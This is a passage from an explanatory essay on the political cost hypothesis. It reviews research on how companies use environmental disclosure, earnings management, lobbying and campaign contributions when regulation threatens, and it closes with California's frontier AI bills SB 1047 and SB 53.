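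Silence of this kind fits the original political cost hypothesis, in which Watts and Zimmerman expected large companies to report lower profits to attract less attention. It also makes the hypothesis easier to misuse. If companies disclose more to placate supporters of regulation and less to placate opponents, a researcher can explain any change after the fact by choosing which side the companies feared. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to measure the threat from each side beforehand.

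Companies' filings suggest that the new threat matters. In *Staying under the radar*, published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, the accounting researcher Khrystyna Bochkay describes a study of 10-Ks, the annual reports that American listed companies file with the SEC. Before 2024, companies almost never mentioned opposition to ESG (environmental, social and governance) programmes as a business risk in these reports, but by 2025 such warnings were a visible part of them. Over the same period, companies used terms such as "ESG", "net zero" and "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) much less, and wrote more about "energy transition" and "human capital management".

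The end of the SEC's climate rule would not by itself give companies much reason to rename their programmes, and it cannot explain why "DEI" disappeared, since the rule did not cover diversity. Bochkay calls the change of vocabulary "ESG camouflage". By 2025, however, the filings also contained less detail on the underlying topics, and Bochkay says the evidence cannot yet fully separate camouflage from a wider retreat. American companies also began to abandon a set of sustainability reporting standards that companies elsewhere were still adopting. That difference points to American politics, but it could reflect either the weaker threat of regulation or the new threat, since both arose mainly in the United States.

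The timing of the decline in environmental talk on earnings calls, where executives discuss results with investors, is more informative. Such talk on S&P 500 companies' calls peaked at the beginning of 2022 and was 76 percent lower three years later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Talk on S&P 500 Earnings Calls Drops by Three-Quarters* (2025). The decline began around the time the SEC proposed its rule, when the threat of regulation was still growing. But the number of companies publishing emissions figures kept rising until 2024, so executives may have become less willing to advertise their climate work well before their companies stopped reporting on it.

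Congress gave companies further reason to be careful. Weeks before the 2024 election, the House passed a bill to limit the SEC's power to require disclosures, one of whose titles was the Prioritizing Economic Growth Over Woke Policies Act, but the Senate did not pass it. IESE Insight's *How corporate ESG disclosure has become a political lightning rod* summarises research by Gaizka Ormazabal and David Schröder, who found that between 2019 and 2022, ideology predicted House members' actions on environmental and social disclosure rules better than campaign contributions, economic interests or public sentiment did. If legislators' votes depend mostly on ideology, a company's report is unlikely to change many of them, so disclosing more has little chance of pre-empting regulation in Congress.

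Neither political explanation accounts especially well for why small companies stopped reporting. The SEC's final rule required only some large companies to disclose emissions, so most small ones had less to avert or prepare for after March 2024. Small companies are also less conspicuous targets for hostile politicians. They may have found that fewer people wanted their reports. Trellis lists weaker investor pressure and the risk of greenwashing claims among the causes.

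Investor pressure may weaken further, because an SEC plan reported in October would restrict shareholder proposals (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*). To separate these causes, researchers could compare large emitters, which gained most when federal regulation retreated, with companies that depend on contracts from Republican-led states, which have most to fear from political attack. The 2025 counts are not broken down this way.

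## Share prices when regulation became more likely

Counts of sentences and questionnaires show what firms published when regulation threatened, but not whether publishing helped them. Investors have a financial stake in whether it did. If they expect a law to cost some firms less than others, they should mark those firms' shares down less when the law becomes more likely.

Researchers measure such markdowns with an *event study*. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, often from about 100 earlier trading days, and use that pattern to predict its return over a few days around the news. The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the predicted one. If a company's shares usually track the market but fall 2 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, the abnormal return is −3 percent. This measure reflects the news only if the news surprised investors, they reacted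 quickly, and nothing else happened to the company in those days.

Suppose a leak at one chemical plant raises the chance of a new law from 20 to 50 percent. The law would cost a second chemical company, worth $10 billion, about $1 billion. Its market value should therefore fall by 0.3 × $1 billion, or $300 million, which is 3 percent. The market value of a third company of the same size should fall by only 1.8 percent if the law would cost it $600 million. If the third company had also published more about its pollution, a researcher would find that more disclosure was associated with a smaller loss.

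The law is equally likely to pass for both companies, so the gap between them comes entirely from what it would cost each one. If one company's reports had made the law less likely, the silent company would have benefited too, so comparing the two cannot show whether disclosure pre-empts regulation. The firms in these studies also published their reports before the threat arose, whereas in the political cost hypothesis the threat comes first. The studies test whether investors expected new rules to cost less for firms that had already disclosed.

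### Chemical shares after Bhopal

Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, studied American chemical firms other than Union Carbide after the Bhopal leak. They scored each firm's financial report from before the leak on whether it mentioned five topics: environmental regulations, efforts to comply, past spending, expected spending and lawsuits. A firm got credit for mentioning a topic even if the news was bad.

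*Shareholders and the environment*, a review of more than 100 event studies by Capelle-Blancard, Desroziers and Scholtens (2021), reports that the 47 firms' shares fell by an average of 1.28 percent over five trading days. It also reports that shares in the firms that had disclosed more moved by only about 0.6 percent, while those in the firms that had disclosed less fell by 5.34 percent. Given the 1.28 percent average, either few firms were in the second group or these figures cover a longer period, probably. Blacconiere and Patten concluded that investors took disclosure as a sign that a firm was managing its exposure to future regulatory costs.

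Heflin and Wallace (2017), in *The BP Oil Spill*, call the evidence on disclosure weak. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain that Blacconiere and Patten found the effect when measuring firm size by revenue but not when using the logarithm of revenue. Large firms usually disclose more, so the effect may partly reflect size itself.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in chemical shares was due to regulation. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, separated firms that used cyanates or isocyanates, chemicals related to the one that leaked, from other chemical makers. The first group lost 1.9 percent over five trading days and the second lost 1.2 percent. Twenty trading days after the news, both groups had recovered their losses, although Union Carbide was still down about 26 percent.

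Those twenty days ended in early January 1985, a month before Florio's group proposed its bills in the House. If investors had marked the shares down because they expected costly laws, they had apparently changed their minds shortly before legislators began writing those laws. Kalra and colleagues prefer another explanation, that investors discount shares heavily while the facts of a disaster are uncertain and reverse part of the discount as they learn more. If so, the shares of a firm that had published more may have fallen less because investors already knew more about its plants.

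### The Superfund amendments

A disaster changes both what investors expect from regulators and how likely they think another disaster is. News about a bill mostly avoids mixing the two. Blacconiere and Northcut (1997), in *Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation*, studied the 1986 amendments to Superfund, the federal law on cleaning up contaminated sites. The amendments set minimum standards for clean-ups and moved most agreements with polluters into the federal courts. The same act contained the right-to-know rules under which Monsanto later published its releases.

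Blacconiere and Northcut studied the share prices of 72 chemical firms around 26 events in 1985 and 1986. Capelle-Blancard and colleagues report an average loss of about 3.3 percent around the legislative steps. For all 26 events, the loss was about 2.3 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Blacconiere and Northcut found "some evidence" that firms with more environmental disclosure in their annual filings lost less.

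The researchers also had an estimate of each firm's Superfund costs, based on EPA data rather than information from the firms. Firms with higher estimated costs lost more. Disclosure still helped to explain the losses after the researchers accounted for these estimates, so investors were not simply using it to guess which firms owned the fewest contaminated sites. As with the Bhopal study, though, the result was sensitive to how the test was set up.

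The firms that disclosed more may even have been the more exposed ones. Riahi-Belkaoui (2001), in *The extent of environmental disclosures*, examined the voluntary disclosures of 51 American chemical firms in their 1984 filings, before the amendments passed. Firms with higher regulatory costs and more environmental risk disclosed more. This fits the political cost hypothesis, but it makes it harder to argue that the disclosers' shares fell less because their operations were cleaner.

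### Oil spills and a nuclear accident

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska on 24 March 1989. Patten and Nance (1998), in *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment*, followed the shares of 25 other oil companies for the next fifteen trading days. The abnormal returns were positive on average, because petrol prices rose sharply after the spill and these companies stood to profit.

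Larger companies gained less, as did those that discussed Alaskan operations in their financial reports and those that had disclosed less about the environment. Patten and Nance inferred that the threat of regulation had limited these companies' gains. Watts and Zimmerman would have predicted the result for size, although a big oil company with many lines of business may also gain proportionately less from expensive petrol.

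Fifteen trading days is a long window, and other studies of the same spill found weaker reactions. According to Capelle-Blancard and colleagues, one found no losses among the five largest oil companies. Another, of 14 companies, found a significant reaction to only one of six events. That event was the news that Exxon and the owners of the Alaskan pipeline might face large damages that their insurance did not cover.

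The threat of regulation was more definite after BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. Within weeks the government had stopped issuing permits for new deepwater wells, and the White House supported removing a $75 million cap on liability for spills. Heflin and Wallace calculated abnormal returns, adjusted for the oil price, and found that companies drilling in American waters lost about 5.4 percent over eight trading days. Those with more environmental disclosure lost less. In an earlier version of their paper, which had 29 such companies, the link with disclosure was generally not statistically significant when they measured size by the logarithm of total assets. They argued that this mattered little because size did not help to explain the losses.

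Heflin and Wallace also checked what the companies published in the year after the spill. Companies wrote more about their plans for handling disasters, but not about environmental spending, liabilities, lawsuits or regulation. Those with worse environmental records were more likely to add material about disaster plans, as legitimacy theory predicts, but their environmental performance then improved, so the additions were not entirely for show. Disclosure had increased after the threat of regulation, but it also increased among companies without rigs in American waters, whose shares had not clearly fallen. Those companies may have been answering the questions everyone was asking about oil companies that year.

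*Measuring CSR disclosure when assessing stock market effects* (Beelitz, Cho and colleagues, 2021) examined 52 utilities with nuclear plants in 16 countries after the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011. Their shares lost an average of 2.24 percent over three trading days. Utilities that disclosed more environmental information lost less, after adjustment for size, reliance on nuclear power and whether the utility was Japanese. Without those adjustments, there was no significant link. Losses did not differ significantly between the 38 utilities that had published a separate social responsibility report and those that had not.

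The best sign that investors were considering policy as well as safety comes from an earlier study that Beelitz and colleagues describe. On the Monday after the accident, Germany ordered its oldest reactors to close and suspended the rest. Shares in German nuclear and conventional utilities fell by an abnormal 3.27 percent that day, while shares in similar utilities elsewhere in Europe did not move significantly.

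The four studies on disasters agree, but Dennis Patten co-wrote three of them, and all four score disclosure in broadly similar ways. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it would be if different researchers had reached it using different methods.

### Why investors might have marked disclosers down less

Researchers usually take a smaller loss to mean that the disclosing firm was better prepared. A company that reports its spending on pollution controls has probably bought some, so a new rule that requires them will cost it less. On this reading, the report gives investors evidence of the equipment, which would protect the company even if it disclosed nothing.

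Another possibility is that investors had already taken the bad news into account. *Differences in Social‐Cost Disclosures* (Freedman and Stagliano, 1991) studied cotton textile firms facing a costly new workplace standard. Share prices fell less at firms that had earlier put numbers on what the standard would cost them. Freedman and Stagliano thought these firms had prepared the market for the expense.

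Suppose that two mills, each worth $500 million, will have to spend $50 million on new equipment to meet a standard. One announced this a year ago, and its shares fell 10 percent then. The other said nothing, and its shares fall 10 percent when officials announce that they will enforce the standard. An event study of the second date would show a loss only at the second mill, even though the rule costs both mills the same amount.

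Investors may also have been too easily reassured. The 1986 law was supposed to work partly by letting investors punish heavy polluters, using the release figures collected in the national Toxics Release Inventory. But Freedman and Patten (2004), in *Evidence on the pernicious effect of financial report environmental disclosure*, found that among 112 firms, environmental disclosure in financial reports softened the market's reaction when the first national figures came out in 1989. If such disclosure can blunt the effect of official pollution figures, a mild fall in a firm's share price after Bhopal may reflect how investors read its disclosure more than how well it was prepared.

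Preparation seems the most likely of the three explanations in the case of the Superfund amendments, because Blacconiere and Northcut had an outside estimate of the costs. None of the studies rules out the other two or shows that disclosure itself distinguished these firms. A firm with an active government relations department might also have lobbied more, or it might have chosen accounting methods that lowered its reported profits, as some chemical firms did after Bhopal.

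Whichever explanation is right, the information that the chemical industry volunteered after Bhopal did not stop Congress from passing the amendments.

### A surprise vote on carbon

The Waxman-Markey bill would have created a national cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed it by 219 votes to 212 on the evening of Friday, 26 June 2009, the first time either chamber had passed such a bill. On Intrade, a website where people bet on political events, only this vote ever pushed the estimated chance of a national system above 50 percent.

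*Voluntary corporate climate initiatives and regulatory threat* (Ilić and Mollet, 2021) uses the vote to compare two voluntary programmes. Members of the Chicago Climate Exchange, which opened in 2003, made legally binding commitments to cut their emissions to 6 percent below an earlier baseline by 2010. Independent auditors checked their figures, and members that cut more than they had promised could sell credits to those that fell short. Climate Leaders was a partnership with the EPA. Its members set their own goals, subject to the agency's review, and reported their emissions to it every year, but they did not need outside verification.

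The stock market had closed by the time of the vote, so Ilić and Mollet measured returns from the following Monday. They dropped every company that had other important news in those days, which left 31 members of the exchange and 41 Climate Leaders. The average abnormal returns, in percent, depend on how far they adjusted for industry:

| Adjustment | Exchange, one day | Exchange, two days | Climate Leaders, one day | Climate Leaders, two days |
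|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for industry | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| For 25 business sectors | −0.24 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.33 |

The adjustment matters because utilities and makers of basic materials accounted for about 60 percent of the exchange's members but 17 percent of the Climate Leaders. After the adjustment, the exchange's members gained about 0.82 percent over two days but had no measurable gain over one day. A two-day gain that large would occur by chance roughly 8 to 11 percent of the time, depending on the test, so it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Climate Leaders had no measurable gain in any version of the analysis.

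Ilić and Mollet infer that investors valued the exchange because it resembled the system in the bill. But their lists show that 12 companies, including DuPont, IBM and American Electric Power, belonged to both of the groups they compared. Ilić and Mollet also tested whether each group's return differed from zero, not whether the two returns differed from each other. With samples this small, a gap of half a percentage point could easily be chance.

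The 0.82 percent gain, if real, understates what investors thought membership would be worth under a carbon law, because the vote only made the law more likely. If the vote raised the chance of the law by 15 percentage points, for example, the gain would imply that membership was worth about 5.5 percent of a company's value under the law (0.82 ÷ 0.15).

The result also concerns something more demanding than disclosure. Climate Leaders were already reporting their emissions to the government, and investors did not clearly reward them for it when the bill passed. An earlier study by Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn found that companies' shares fell by about 1 percent over three days when they announced that they were joining Climate Leaders. Ilić and Mollet found no significant reaction when companies joined the exchange. If investors did prefer exchange members, the reason could have been the binding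 targets, the auditing or the practice at trading. Members might also have joined because they could already cut emissions cheaply, in which case they learned little from the exchange and membership merely identified them.

Some evidence links disclosure alone to higher share prices. Ilić and Mollet cite a 2011 study by Kim and Lyon, which found that companies taking part in CDP rose in value in 2004, when Russia unexpectedly ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emission limits.

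Share prices can also help show when a threat began. Capelle-Blancard and colleagues describe a study in which the shares of coal-burning companies fell when the EPA issued the final Clean Power Plan in 2015, but not when it issued the draft in 2014. Hsueh's work on disclosure treats the draft as the start of the threat. Investors may have expected the draft, or doubted that it would survive. If companies had expected it too, some could have begun to respond before 2014, and a comparison that starts the threat in that year would understate the response.

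### The end of the Chicago Climate Exchange

Support for Waxman-Markey weakened over the following year, and Senate Democrats abandoned it on 22 July 2010. In September the EPA announced it would end Climate Leaders. In November the exchange said it would close its trading programme because companies had lost interest in trading credits without a federal law.

Pre-emption and preparation both predict that voluntary action will fade once a threat has gone, but preparation explains the exchange better. A company that wanted to persuade Congress that cap-and-trade was unworkable or unnecessary is unlikely to have spent years helping to run a working example. Members were practising for the system they expected, and some may have hoped to profit from it. But the price of the exchange's credits fell from an average of about $3 a ton in 2005–2008 to around $1 in 2009, the year the House passed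 the bill. That would be odd if traders had expected the credits to count under a federal system. The members' schedule of cuts also ended in 2010, so they would have had to agree on new targets that year even if the bill had still been under consideration.

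## Lower reported profits, lobbying and campaign money as alternatives to disclosure

Besides publishing information, a company that faces a costly law can lobby the legislature, help pay for politicians' campaigns, or report lower profits, which is the response Watts and Zimmerman originally proposed. Economists call two such tools *substitutes* if using one makes the other less worthwhile, and *complements* if it makes the other more worthwhile.

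The large firm in the earlier example would lose $200 million under a bill with a 40 percent chance of passing, and its $1.5 million report lowers that chance to 38 percent. If a $3 million lobbying campaign would, on its own, also lower the chance by two percentage points, it would be worth $4 million, more than it costs. But if the report has already persuaded most of the legislators who were open to persuasion, the campaign might lower the chance by only one more point. It would then be worth $2 million, less than it costs, and the firm would not lobby after publishing its report. If the report gave lobbyists evidence to show legislators, the campaign might lower the chance by three points, and the firm would have more reason to lobby than it had without the report.

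If disclosure is a substitute for lobbying, campaign donations and lower reported profits, firms that disclose a lot should lobby less, donate less and lower their reported profits less than equally threatened firms that disclose little. If it is a complement, heavy disclosers should do more of all three. If firms disclose for reasons unrelated to politics, there should be no particular connection. Which of these is true also affects how to interpret a study that finds no increase in disclosure under threat, because the firms may have responded in another way.

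### The part of profit that managers choose

A company's profit can differ from its cash flow. A company that ships $10 million of chemicals in December counts the sale in that year's profit even if the customer pays in February, and it subtracts an estimate of how much customers will never pay. If managers put that estimate at 6 percent instead of 2 percent, reported profit is $400,000 lower, although cash flow is unchanged. Accountants call the adjustments that turn cash flow into profit *accruals*. Accounting rules determine some of them, and those that depend on managers' judgement are called *discretionary accruals*.

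Outsiders can't observe that judgement, so researchers estimate what a company's accruals would normally be and treat the rest as discretionary. Most use a version of a model that Jones published in 1991, in a study of firms during import relief investigations, when looking unprofitable helps a firm's case for protection. The version in Choi and Lai's *E vs. G* (2025), a study of Chinese companies, is

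accruals / assets = *a* × (1 / assets) + *b* × (change in revenue − change in receivables) / assets + *c* × plant and equipment / assets + residual

Assets are from the previous year, and receivables are what customers owe. Researchers fit the equation to companies in the same industry and year and use the residual as their estimate of discretionary accruals.

Suppose the fit gives *b* = 0.1 and *c* = −0.08, and *a* is small enough to ignore. A company has $1 billion in assets and $600 million in plant, and its revenue grew by $100 million more than its receivables did. Growth adds $10 million to its normal accruals and plant subtracts $48 million, mostly because of depreciation, for a total of −$38 million. If its actual accruals are −$60 million, its discretionary accruals are −$22 million, or −2.2 percent of assets.

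Managers trying to lower reported profits could have produced that figure, but so could anything the equation leaves out, such as the write-off of a damaged plant, which also makes accruals unusually negative. Choi and Lai acknowledge that they do not observe managers distorting anything. The effect is also mostly temporary, since a company that overestimates its bad debts this year will have to correct the estimate later, which raises profit then. The tactic therefore suits a threat that managers expect to be short-lived.

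### Chemical firms and the Superfund law

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped industrial waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York, and over the next two decades the chemicals leached into the surrounding neighbourhood. Congressional investigations in 1979 publicised the harm and revealed that the canal was one of thousands of such sites (Levin Center, *Love Canal*, 2022). Congress responded in 1980 with the Superfund law. The chemical industry had a lot at stake, because excise taxes on crude oil and on the basic chemicals the industry uses as raw materials initially financed the fund (EPA economic analysis, 2018).

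In *Earnings Management of Chemical Firms in Response to Political Costs from Environmental Legislation*, Cahan, Chavis and Elmendorf (1997) examined chemical firms' accruals while Congress was considering the law. According to Choi and Lai's summary, firms with higher political costs were more likely to use accruals that lowered their profits when the debate was at its height.

This is close to a direct test of the original hypothesis, because the industry faced a specific bill that would tax it, which Congress later passed. An excise tax depends on how much of a product a company sells, so a company with low profits owes as much per ton as one with high profits. Low profits could therefore help only by supporting the argument that the industry could not afford the tax, or by making the industry a less attractive target.

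Reporting lower profits may be more useful against an agency that is deciding how much to collect from a particular firm. Superfund made several kinds of company liable for a contaminated site, including its present and past owners, the companies that produced the waste and some that transported it. *Earnings Management to Minimize Superfund Clean-up and Transaction Costs* (Johnston and Rock, 2005) analysed the 1981 to 1995 accruals of 612 companies that the EPA had identified as potentially responsible parties. It found what it calls robust evidence that the companies with most to gain used income-reducing discretionary accruals in the years when the EPA identified them. It found only modest evidence that companies changed their behaviour when the agency changed its approach to enforcement.

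The sample is large and spans fifteen years, so a single recession or scandal is unlikely to explain the result. But a company named as a responsible party has probably acquired a real liability. If it sets aside money for the clean-up, as a careful accountant might advise, its accruals become more negative without any manipulation. The law was also already in force, so these companies were trying to reduce a political cost by paying less under it, rather than to prevent its passage.

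Companies have used the same method when facing threats unrelated to pollution. Choi and Lai cite a 1998 study by Han and Wang, which found that oil companies used accruals to lower their reported profits during the 1990 Persian Gulf crisis, when a sudden rise in prices had made those profits politically awkward. *Strategic manoeuvres in the political arena* (2025), a review of 23 papers from 1991 to 2022, concludes that political costs have a significant effect on reported earnings, and lists environmental disclosure among the factors that change the strength of that effect.

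### Air monitors in China

The best recent evidence on lower reported profits comes from China. In 2012 the government announced a network of automatic stations that would send air pollution readings directly to the central government and the public. Local officials could no longer easily tamper with the readings, and polluting companies could expect closer attention.

Choi and Lai compared 759 companies in polluting industries, such as steel, cement and coal, with 1,696 other companies between 2009 and 2014. The average size of discretionary accruals, whether they raised or lowered profits, rose at polluting companies by about 1.7 percent of assets relative to the others. This was a large change compared with the sample average of 7.8 percent. Polluting companies also became about 10 percentage points more likely to have accruals that lowered profits. The two groups had not differed significantly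 in the years before the announcement, which supports the parallel trends assumption.

The effect was largest where Watts and Zimmerman would expect it. The increase was 2.6 percent of assets at larger companies and 0.9 percent at smaller ones. It was 3.2 percent at companies whose profitability had grown quickly in 2011 and 1.3 percent at the rest. It was also larger at companies with headquarters within three kilometres of a monitoring station, although a head office can be far from the factory that pollutes.

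Managers may have written cautious accounts simply because they expected the clampdown to hurt their companies. Choi and Lai tested this by checking how closely share returns followed changes in reported profits. If the accounts had contained more honest bad news, this link should have strengthened after 2012. It weakened at polluting companies, which suggests that their reported figures had become less informative.

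Choi and Lai also suggest that companies turned to manipulating their accounts because the monitors made pollution data harder to manipulate. That would be substitution, but local governments had manipulated the readings while companies prepared the accounts, so it is unclear that anyone replaced one tool with the other. The study also does not measure companies' environmental disclosures. Like Johnston and Rock's study, it concerns a policy that the government had already adopted.

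### Whether disclosure replaced lower profits after Bhopal

Researchers can test whether disclosure is a substitute for lower reported profits only by measuring both at the same firms. Patten and Trompeter (2003), in *Corporate responses to political costs*, did this for 40 American chemical firms around the Bhopal leak of early December 1984. The timing was useful because a firm whose financial year ended that month had about four weeks left, which was too little time to change its sales much but enough to reconsider its accounting estimates.

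Choi and Lai report that the firms had significantly negative discretionary accruals after the leak. Patten and Trompeter also found that the accruals were less negative at firms that had already disclosed more about the environment, according to Gerged, Al-Haddad and Al-Hajri (2020) in *Is earnings management associated with corporate environmental disclosure?*. Patten and Trompeter took this as a sign that managers think of environmental disclosure as a tool for reducing political and social pressure, so firms that had already used it had less need to report lower profits.

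Differences in firm size do not easily explain the negative link between disclosure and lowering profits. Large firms tend to disclose more, and under the political cost hypothesis they also have more reason to lower their profits, so size should have produced a positive link. Differences in exposure to regulation should have done the same, since the chemical firms with higher regulatory costs also disclosed more, as Riahi-Belkaoui found. The negative link is more persuasive because it appears despite these differences.

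A better objection is that firms that disclosed heavily may have been better prepared for new rules. Blacconiere and Patten gave this explanation for why such firms' shares fell less after the leak. If a law would cost a firm less, the firm has less reason to do anything about it, whether or not its reports persuade anybody. Riahi-Belkaoui's result counts against this explanation too, though it doesn't rule it out.

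The other objection is that some managers are more candid than others. A manager who describes the firm's pollution frankly may also be reluctant to distort its profits, for reasons unrelated to Congress. Kim, Park and Wier, in *Is earnings quality associated with CSR*, found that socially responsible American firms used discretionary accruals less than other firms to manage their earnings, and that regulators were less likely to investigate their executives for accounting violations. But *The asymmetric relationship between corporate environmental responsibility and earnings management*, which covers 2,171 American firms, supports the candour explanation less. Firms with recognised environmental strengths managed their earnings about as much as environmentally neutral firms did, while firms with environmental problems managed theirs more.

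Later studies of disclosure and accruals mostly lack a sudden threat like Bhopal, and their results vary:

| Study | Companies | Link between disclosure and earnings management |
|---|---|---|
| Patten and Trompeter | 40 American chemical firms after Bhopal | Heavier disclosers lowered profits less |
| Sun and colleagues | 245 British companies, 2006–2007 | None |
| Gerged and colleagues | Companies listed in Kuwait, 2010–2014 | Negative |
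| *Carbon Emission and Financial Reporting Quality* | Heavily polluting Chinese companies, 2012–2018 | Negative |

Sun, Habbash and colleagues' British study, *Corporate Environmental Disclosure and Earnings Management*, is the most obvious challenge to Patten and Trompeter. Sun and colleagues found no link between disclosure and earnings management in their main test, or among the 178 companies whose accruals lowered their profits. They concluded that British managers were not using disclosure to make government action less likely. That conclusion goes too far, because they did not study a particular threatened law, so managers may have had little to avert. The disclosure score also ran only from 0 to 3, and at least half the companies scored zero, which left little variation for a test to detect.

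The negative results are ambiguous for a different reason. Gerged and colleagues think that companies in Kuwait disclosed more and reported more accurately to reduce the chance of formal or informal action against them. *Carbon Emission and Financial Reporting Quality* treats the smaller discretionary accruals of companies with more carbon disclosure as a sign of better accounts. Both interpretations concern accuracy in general, which improves whether a company stops overstating its profits or stops understating them. Only a company that stops understating them has given up the tactic that Watts and Zimmerman described.

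Gerged and colleagues also describe a 2011 study by Yip and colleagues, which found that the direction of the link depended on the industry. Companies that reported more on social responsibility managed their earnings less in American oil and gas but more in the food industry. Yip and colleagues attributed the difference to the political environment. Oil companies are the more obvious political targets, so this roughly fits the idea that disclosure replaces lower reported profits only where politicians are paying attention, though two industries are not enough to establish it.

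### Campaign money alongside disclosure

Political spending appears to accompany disclosure rather than replace it. In *Corporate Political Strategy*, Cho, Patten and Roberts (2006) examined 119 American firms in environmentally sensitive industries during the 2001–2002 election cycle. After adjusting for size and industry, they found that firms with worse environmental records spent more on political activities. Firms that spent more also disclosed more about the environment in their financial reports. Cho and colleagues describe disclosure and political spending as "complementary tactics" for managing pressure from public policy.

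A positive link is weaker evidence for complements than it looks, because a firm with a lot to lose will probably do more of everything. Suppose two firms with little exposure to a bill each have $1 million to spend on their political problems, while two with high exposure each have $10 million:

| Firm | Exposure to the bill | Spending on disclosure | Spending on politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |
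| B | Low | $0.3 million | $0.7 million |
| C | High | $7 million | $3 million |
| D | High | $4 million | $6 million |

At a given level of exposure, each extra dollar these firms spend on disclosure reduces their political spending by a dollar, so they treat the two as substitutes. But a researcher who compared all four firms without measuring exposure would find that those spending the most on disclosure also spent the most on politics, and might conclude that the two kinds of spending are complements.

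Adjusting for size and industry removes only part of this problem, because firms of the same size in the same industry can still differ in how much they pollute. Cho and colleagues' first result shows that such differences affect political spending. If heavier polluters also write more about the environment, as legitimacy theory predicts, their pollution alone could explain the link between political spending and disclosure.

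In two studies co-written by Dennis Patten, researchers offered opposite patterns as evidence that disclosure is a political tool. Companies that disclosed heavily did less to lower their reported profits in the Bhopal study, but gave more campaign money in the election study. These claims can both be true, since lowering profits and giving campaign money are different alternatives to disclosure. But if either pattern can support the theory, researchers need to specify in advance which one they expect for each alternative.

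Cho, Chen and Roberts (2008), in *The Politics Of Environmental Disclosure Regulation In The Chemical And Petroleum Industries*, studied contributions from the industries' political action committees, the funds through which American companies channel donations to candidates. After Bhopal, the firms in their sample gave significant amounts to legislators who had influence over the 1986 right-to-know act. Cho, Chen and Roberts concluded that the money "may have affected" the roll-call vote on an amendment concerning disclosure.

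Their caution is sensible, because donors tend to support legislators who already agree with them. A legislator who took money from the chemical industry and voted with it might have voted the same way without the money. The contributions do show that firms spent money resisting compulsory disclosure itself while their industry was volunteering information to its neighbours.

A firm can volunteer information and oppose mandatory disclosure without contradicting itself. When it volunteers information, it chooses what to include, when to publish it and how to explain it, whereas the 1986 act required totals that outsiders could add up and rank. For a firm with large releases, a voluntary programme might mainly have served to strengthen the case against those totals, and campaign money would help to get that case heard. But Cho, Chen and Roberts did not compare each firm's contributions with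 its own disclosure, so the firms that gave most may not have been the ones that volunteered most.

### Companies that opposed the SEC's climate rule

*Corporate opposition to climate change disclosure regulation in the United States* (Lashitew and Mu, 2025) examines which companies resist compulsory disclosure. It uses OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to score the tone of letters that 146 large companies sent to the SEC about its proposed climate disclosure rule.

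The average letter was mildly supportive. Energy companies were the most opposed and service companies the least. Companies with higher direct emissions were more opposed, but emissions from purchased energy or from suppliers and customers made no significant difference. Companies that already disclosed a lot about the environment and companies with politically liberal boards were less opposed.

The SEC's climate rule would have compelled disclosure, so it would have cost heavy disclosers less. That could explain why they did less to oppose it, even if disclosure doesn't replace lobbying. In *Which companies are opposed to the SEC's new climate change disclosure law?* (2024), Lashitew and Mu suggest this explanation for well-governed companies, which would have had less extra work to do. In terms of the lobbying formula, these companies had a smaller *L*. To show that disclosure replaces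 lobbying, researchers would need a rule that costs heavy and light disclosers the same.

Tone is also an imperfect measure of opposition. A company can praise the SEC's aims and then ask it to drop the most expensive requirement. It can also let trade groups oppose the rule on its behalf. The Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed compulsory climate disclosure for years and went to court against the final rule. InfluenceMap's *Industry Groups and the SEC Climate Disclosure Rule* (2024) found that their position matched that of their most hostile members. A company that wrote a friendly letter while paying dues to the Chamber was therefore helping to fund opposition to the rule, even if its managers did not intend this.

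### How far the tools replace each other

The evidence suggests that firms use lower reported profits as a substitute for disclosure and, more weakly, that political spending complements disclosure. Patten and Trompeter's result is hard to attribute to differences in exposure to regulation, because more exposed firms should both disclose more and report lower profits, which would hide any substitution. However, it comes from 40 firms in one industry after one disaster. The positive link between disclosure and political spending comes from a larger sample, but differences in exposure could have produced it on their own.

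The split, if real, would make some sense. Lower reported profits and a reassuring environmental report both make a firm a less likely target of public anger, so a firm that has one may not need the other. Campaign contributions and lobbying reach the legislators who write the bill, and a firm may find them easier to persuade if it has a good report to point to. A cleaner test would use a change that affects only one tool, such as a new limit on corporate donations. Donations and disclosure would be substitutes if firms that had relied on donations then published more than similar firms that had not, and complements if they published less.

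A count of what a firm publishes measures only part of its response to a threatened law. The firm may also be spending heavily on lobbyists, whether it publishes a great deal or nothing new, as AI developers could when California's legislators considered regulating their industry.

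## California's frontier AI bills and the costs they threatened

Two California bills threatened AI developers with very different political costs. SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers and exposed them to large penalties and damages if their models caused serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

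State senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills, which applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each bill required a *safety framework*, a published policy on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A developer that voluntarily published one was therefore already doing part of what each bill required.

### SB 1047: safety duties and liability

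Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. An early version would have required developers to determine that a model was safe before training it. By 26 March, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other business groups had written to senators to oppose the bill. The Senate passed it anyway on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported in July that Congress had mostly given up on regulating AI until after that year's elections. The most immediate threat to developers therefore came from California.

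Legislators amended the bill five times between 5 June and 22 August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The August changes removed a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate approved the final version the next day.

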